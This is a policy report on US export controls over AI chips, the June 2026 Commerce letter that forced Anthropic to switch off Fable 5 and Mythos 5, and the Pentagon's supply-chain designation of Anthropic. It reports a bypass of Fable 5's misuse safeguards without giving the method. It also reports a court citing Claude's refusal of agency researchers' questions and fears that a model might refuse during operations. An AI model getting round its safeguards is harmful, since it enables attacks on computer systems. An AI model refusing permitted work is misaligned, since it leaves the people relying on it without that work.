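Most US agencies have to publish a draft rule, consider comments and defend the final version in court if someone sues. Congress exempted most export control decisions from these duties. BIS still publishes its general rules with reasons and usually invites comments, but it often issues them as "interim final rules", which can take effect before anyone has commented. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) was one such rule.

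An "is informed" letter skips even that.

| | Public rule | "Is informed" letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Every company in the trade | The company that receives it |
| Text and reasons | In the Federal Register, the government's official journal | Often public only if the company discloses them |
| Comments from outsiders | Usually, though often after the rule takes effect | None |
| Start | On publication or a later date | On receipt |
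| How BIS reverses it | Another published rule | Another letter, or a licence |

Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 chips. It told investors that the government wanted to prevent military use in China, according to Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*. The public rule came about six weeks later. In November 2024, BIS sent TSMC a letter that stopped it from supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In June 2026, the government used an export control directive to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* describes that action as relatively ad hoc.

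Speed is a good reason to use a letter. The Congressional Research Service points out that a slow process can give Chinese companies warning and time to stockpile. But because officials can drop a letter at any time, they can also easily offer to do so in negotiations. In 2025, BIS told makers of chip design software that they needed licences for sales to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

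### From the October 2022 controls to the H200

In October 2022, BIS published the first broad controls on AI chips, covering those that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data link (from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second for the A100) and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. In October 2023, BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, or processing performance relative to chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it runs finished models well. Because the thresholds were public, Nvidia's engineers could design a new chip to fit them each time.

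The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for 18 allies and partners, caps for many other countries and a presumption of denial for the most sensitive ones. Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, during which companies relied on a promise that BIS would not enforce it.

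The US government reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 in the same year. BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, and Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. In July, the government indicated that it would approve sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. The two companies agreed in August to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. The Congressional Research Service identifies two possible legal obstacles to such payments: the Constitution prohibits federal taxes on exports, and a statute forbids BIS to charge fees for export licences.

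President Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has six to seven times the H20's TPP, to approved Chinese customers. BIS implemented the decision in a January 2026 rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce chip production available to US customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The plan also included a 25 per cent payment to the US government.

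The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) gives Teter's account of how Chinese buyers had a say in the security conditions for H200 sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter draft conditions around early 2026. Teter passed them to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with several US agencies, at Kessler's request. The committee's Republican majority wrote this summary, and its heading, which says that "Chinese Military Companies" helped to write the conditions, is more pointed than the account beneath it. Agencies often consult the companies that their rules affect, but a public comment period would have let critics and competitors read the edits and reply.

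### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent computing power in other countries. A rule from October 2023 banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the growth of data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries.

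Under an interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A training run that takes 20,000 H100s about 87 days would take 750 of them more than six years, so the limit is far below what a frontier developer uses.

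The rule also covers chips already installed. An operator needs BIS's authorisation if it later starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit, and operators that already do have 90 days to get a licence. Separately, advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they go to a company whose headquarters or parent is in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt from the data centre rule.

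The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate it. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule already covered such rentals. The law firm also sees signs of a dispute within the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the date National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) expected it to take effect.

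### Controls in the Netherlands and Taiwan

The United States shares control of chipmaking with other governments. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China since 2019. In September 2023 it began to require licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, and a year later it added two older models. The US government had negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls with its own. It also had some leverage, because its foreign direct product rule can apply to foreign machines that contain American technology.

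Taiwan requires its companies to get a licence before they sell sensitive technology to organisations on its own restricted list. It added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, about seven months after the American letter to TSMC. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments make their own decisions, but they have mostly followed US policy on AI chips. Neither has the main say over H200 sales, because Nvidia is an American company. But a Dutch refusal to supply ASML's newest chipmaking machines would affect Chinese factories for years, whereas BIS can approve H200 sales one month and stop them the next.

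### How many of the approved chips reached China?

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS's licensing records for AI chips on 19 November 2026, using a power in the export control law. The records run from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Companies had applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, almost all from Nvidia and AMD. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approvals of 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May.

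AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler testified on 14 July to "minimal exports" of H200s to China. His testimony is consistent with the records, because the first shipments could have left in the two months between them. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Even if eight companies received that many, the total would be less than a tenth of what BIS approved. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

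If the approved H200s had arrived, they would have nearly doubled the AI computing power that Chinese companies owned. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that these companies had the equivalent of roughly a million H100s, and an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, complained that more than 30 per cent of the chips "sent to China" went to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but that figure is the share of chips approved, not shipped. The timing also weakens his point, because Alibaba, Baidu and BYD joined the list only in June 2026, according to *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) on RedState, a conservative news site. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, and its 150,000 chips are about 17 per cent of the total. BIS therefore approved a large sale to one company that the Pentagon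 had already listed, which is still hard to reconcile with a strict security review.

Beijing probably accounts for part of the gap between approvals and deliveries. The Congressional Research Service reports that after the US government approved the H20 in 2025, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China. Chinese buyers need Beijing's approval too, so either government can stop a sale.

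### Enforcement and the Megaspeed case

BIS is a small agency for this work, with fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, and Nvidia takes in that amount in less than five hours. In 2023, BIS took an average of 38 days to process a licence application. In August 2025, officials described the worst backlog of applications in more than 30 years, with important posts vacant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. Companies cannot ship while they wait, so a staff shortage can block exports for months without anyone deciding to refuse them.

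Checking where chips go after a sale is harder still. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia and served Chinese customers including Alibaba. Serving them was not illegal in itself, but US authorities suspected that some chips had gone on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement on 17 November 2026 that Commerce had opened the investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June 2025. According to the New York Times, Teter emailed the investigators that August, asking for a meeting and saying that Kessler had allowed him to contact them. The investigators declined, partly because Nvidia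 was still a possible subject of the inquiry. International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy* relays that Kessler then told them to follow the regulations, and that Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request and handed over the case.

NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* stresses that the order of events does not prove that Nvidia caused the transfer. There is also no evidence that Kessler told the investigators to change their findings, and a criminal case is a more serious step than an administrative one. The transfer is a weaker explanation for why Commerce did not follow other agencies' proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Prosecutors sometimes avoid public action that could alert a suspect, but the visit in June had already alerted Megaspeed.

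Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November 2026, its first additions to the list since October 2025. By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay, and a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had made front-page news. One of the six companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to fight it, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

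A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The joint statement praised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and cited charges against 17 people in six smuggling investigations. McGuire argued that the listing left out a footnote that normally extends such bans to foreign-made goods. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS rejected this and said exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

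Nvidia had privately decided to stop selling to Megaspeed more than a year before the public decision, though sources differ on the date. The joint statement says Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, while the House Foreign Affairs Committee quotes Teter saying he ordered the block in October 2025. The block may also have been incomplete, since Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told the manufacturers that build and distribute its servers in Southeast Asia.

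### Have the controls worked?

The controls have made chips scarce in China, whose companies hold a very small share of the world's computing power given that its economy is the second largest. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs a House committee on China, compared 200,000 Huawei chips with the 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025). He was arguing for tighter controls, and the Huawei figure is based on the assumption that the company's output did not grow, so the real gap was probably smaller.

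The effect on models is less clear. Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. That is a short lag for companies with so much less hardware. Chinese developers use efficient training methods and can learn from published models and research. Without controls, they would presumably have bought more chips and trailed by less, but nobody can measure how much less. The shortage probably limits how many large experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users they can serve more than it limits the quality of their best model.

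Some chips also arrived despite the controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's B300 chips, which the company is not allowed to sell in China, recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. For large developers, renting chips was probably easier than smuggling them. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips abroad.

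U.S. export controls probably sped up China's existing policy of building a self-sufficient chip industry, by giving Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei. Nvidia and AMD argue that tighter controls push China to build a complete chip industry, and Huawei's growing market share supports their argument. But China adopted its self-sufficiency plan in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, and its officials have discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

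### Congress tries to bind the agency

Members of both parties want to take some of these decisions away from BIS. None of the four main bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block chip sales to China; a revised version permanently bans sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them | Passed committee in January; under discussion for the defence bill |
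| Chip Security Act | Require ways to verify where exported chips are | Under discussion for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US controls on chipmaking machines | Under discussion for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power over access to chips through the cloud | Passed the House in January; not law |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. That version called for a review like the one for arms sales and a ban of at least two years on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The ban would constrain BIS much more than the review. To block an arms sale, Congress has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never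 stopped a sale this way. The ban would leave BIS no discretion over Blackwell chips while it lasted.

Supporters now hope to attach the chip provisions to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and presidents rarely veto. They have failed before. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Congress planned to drop limits on Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales from that year's bill, which Bloomberg described as a win for Nvidia's lobbying. This time, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding restrictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers were still circulating revised texts at the start of December.

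Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has promised more questions about Nvidia's sales to China, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). Unless one of the bills passes, BIS can keep approving licences under the January 2026 rule while it answers those questions.

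## Can a government order a released model withdrawn?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed controls on two Anthropic AI models that customers were already using. It did so through an "is informed" letter, a tool it had previously used to stop chip sales. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide within hours. The controls lasted 18 days and ended before any court decided whether Commerce had the power to impose them.

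### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with different protections. Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defending computer systems against attack.

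Commerce's letter arrived on Friday, 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required Anthropic to cut off "any foreign national", in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Legally, the letter imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban. But the requirement applied immediately, and BIS typically takes longer to process an application than these controls lasted.

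The restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the letter also covered foreign citizens living in the United States without permanent residence. Many people also use a model through their employer's software and have no account of their own. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company's internal tools and automated agents may pass on requests from foreign staff. Anthropic could have tried to sort its customers, but each mistake would have risked breaking export law. It instead switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running.

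On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because its users were few and vetted. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

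### Two accounts of the flaw

The government and Anthropic agree that somebody found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how much it mattered.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's side, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export control a reluctant last resort.

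Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. In a later post, the company added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

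Anthropic's claim about the severity of the flaw is more specific and easier to check, because anyone with the original report could repeat the comparison, but it is still based on a company's test of its own product. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought highly of safeguards that Commerce had judged too weak to leave in place.

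The claim that Anthropic refused to act has some support. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, and Anthropic doesn't deny this in either of its two posts. But refusing to withdraw a product is different from refusing to repair it, and Anthropic had a repair ready within three weeks.

The trusted partner was Amazon, an Anthropic investor and cloud supplier, whose researchers had found the bypass. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken concerns about the safeguards to the White House. Whether or not Amazon wanted a shutdown, its report affected a finished model more visibly than any known use of a cloud company's shares or contracts.

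### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The company also published four commitments:

- Government evaluators get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.
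- Anthropic notifies the government quickly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary testing standard.

Anthropic describes these commitments as a mix of existing practice and new proposals. In the letter that partly restored Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and of Anthropic's commitment to work on protocols for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Neither the commitments nor the quoted parts of the letter mention a penalty if Anthropic falls short. Officials kept some say over access, because Anthropic continued to coordinate with them on which further partners could use Mythos 5.

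Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also begun drafting a common scale for rating bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. No agreed scale existed in June, so Commerce could treat the finding as grave while Anthropic treated it as trivial.

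The shutdown had little lasting effect on competition. Bove writes that the restoration returned the market to where it had been two weeks earlier. The new filter and the promise of early access have lasted longer, and they are the main evidence that Commerce influenced anything beyond 18 days of sales.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter relied on. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is an odd basis for an order that covered foreigners from every country and identified no military-intelligence use. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits the subject better, but Commerce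 still had to show that giving someone access to a model is an export.

Under the regulations, sending controlled technology out of the country is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in California who gives controlled designs to an Indian colleague on a temporary visa has exported them to India.

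The legal dispute is over the meaning of "release". An employee who can copy a model's weights has received the technology, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay accept that export controls probably apply in that case. An ordinary user gets answers to questions, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

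Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. With great effort, engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations exclude that running version from deemed exports. It is hard to see why distillation should justify treating a chatbot differently.

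Rozenshtein suggests that a particular answer might instead count as technology, because the regulations define technology broadly enough to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. But Commerce's letter named the two models, not any type of answer. It also restricted access to answers that the models had not yet written, which looks like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release.

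Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "at least facially plausible" and the facts murky. Even on his reading, a ban on all foreign access depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which is disputed. He also doubts that remote use counts as an export, and notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to close this gap. The Harvard essay goes further, arguing that the government's probable theory is a considerable stretch and that Anthropic might have invoked an exception for widely distributed software. Rozenshtein wrote the day before the letter became public, so the Harvard essay draws on better evidence, and it makes the stronger case on ordinary users. A control on weights alone would still have hurt Anthropic, because it could have kept foreign researchers from the models they were working on.

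Another statute, the emergency sanctions law, might not have helped. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the letter, and one of its customers sued the US government. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June, it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion told the court that it had lost its main development tool "instantaneously" and that no company could catch up after falling behind in such a fast-moving market, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

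Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case raised broader questions about government authority, but no judge answered them. Short orders have a practical advantage for the government because a court rarely decides a new legal question in a week, and once the government lifts an order, the people it harmed have little left to ask a judge for.

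Members of Congress questioned BIS head Jeffrey Kessler about the letter at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he would not confirm or deny the report about Jassy. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Commerce therefore needed less agreement from other departments to cut off every foreign user than it normally needs to license one shipment of chips.

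Democrats objected most to the lack of general rules. Pramila Jayapal saw a risk of ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks complained that major policy is increasingly made through private letters to individual companies. A Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

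### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court with another part of the government, the Pentagon. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The Pentagon later insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

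Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday in February 2026 to agree. When it did not, he announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes both announcements. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a military procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The legal effect was much narrower than his announcement. MeriTalk explained that contractors had to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

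Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, it won a preliminary injunction in March and the case on 27 August. The judge found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The military procurement statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, and the judge did not accept that Anthropic was an adversary.

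The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation, although it expected Anthropic to suffer "some irreparable harm". On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" might disrupt or manipulate a system, so the majority did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court had evidence of two earlier problems. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had opposed a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA as also requiring malicious intent.

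The Pentagon had also skipped steps that FASCSA requires before a designation. The majority treated this as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Courts reviewed this decision, unlike the Commerce letter, but the statute's procedure did little to restrain the Pentagon.

| | Commerce letter | FASCSA designation |
| --- | --- | --- |
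| What officials wanted | A repair or a withdrawal | Use of Claude for all lawful purposes |
| Who lost access | All users of two models | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it |
| In force | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Since March 2026 |
| Anthropic's response | Complied and negotiated | Sued |
| Court ruling | None | Upheld 2–1; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few for a confident forecast.

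The designation has lasted far longer than the shutdown and affected far fewer people. It also puts pressure on a different decision. Commerce wanted a safer filter or no release, while the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what its own staff could do with the model.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

The Trump administration treated Anthropic more harshly than comparable companies, but the reason is less certain. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, several of those models could do what alarmed officials. Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing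 what the threat was and what steps were needed to fix it.

The Pentagon has also accepted limits from another developer. OpenAI says its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are close to the two limits that Anthropic wanted, but the contracts could still differ in an important way, such as who decides whether a planned use breaks a limit.

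There are innocent explanations too. Anthropic had called its first Mythos model too dangerous for broad release, and it says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a critic who argued that the company had itself supplied the government's legal case. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, although a request leaves a company free to bargain before it loses any customers. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) reports that supply-chain restrictions now apply to the Chinese developer DeepSeek as well, although a Chinese supplier is a more usual target for such powers than an American one.

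The courts disagree about motive. The California judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the FASCSA order was a response to the rejected contract term and was unrelated to the company's advocacy. Neither finding concerns Commerce, so neither establishes why Lutnick sent the June letter.

The government also treated countries inconsistently. BIS approved large sales of AI chips to China in the months before the letter, but Commerce then barred British and Canadian users from two American models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, wrote that he had "no words" for an administration that wanted to export advanced chips to China but keep the best American models from Britain.

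Commerce's reach also had technical limits. It could not have recalled Fable 5 by letter if Anthropic had published the model's weights. Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, but Commerce could not switch that model off in China.

### Do developers now need permission?

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary early-access arrangement for "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA) designates these models based on their cyber capabilities, and the government can then examine them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order also created a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities.

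Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The order rules this out, because nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, which compares the texts, finds that the May draft was already voluntary and contained the same prohibition, so the order probably changed less than The Next Web's report suggests. Commerce's June letter relied on older export law and so did not break the prohibition, but it meant that Anthropic faced a licence requirement ten days after the president had promised not to create one through this order.

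Testing before release did not protect Fable 5. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. The order's process was not ready because agencies had until 1 August to define a covered model. A company that cooperates today has no published assurance that Commerce will not act against its model afterwards.

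A company that stays out of the order's process takes a greater risk. At the July hearing, Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers did not follow the process, and that the industry now knew this. The law firm Skadden had already told developers, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), to consider adding the 30 days to their release schedules.

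Participation was still voluntary in late November, and no general law required developers to get federal approval before a release. The request about GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's promise of early access suggest that officials now have a regular say before some releases. OpenAI supports federal testing, possibly through CAISI, which publishes standards. The NSA's benchmarks, however, are secret, so outsiders cannot check how many models the government has examined since June or whether it asked for changes.

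## How do developers decide what to train and what to release?

Frontier developers have no general duty to get approval before releasing a new model, so each developer usually decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. It makes that decision under a safety framework that it wrote and can change.

### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High generally needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified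 what those safeguards have to achieve.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help. The decision to release a new model then goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that safety training doesn't hide what it can do.
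2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the results. A high score suggests that the model has crossed a threshold, but the group weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff list the ways in which it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that they work.
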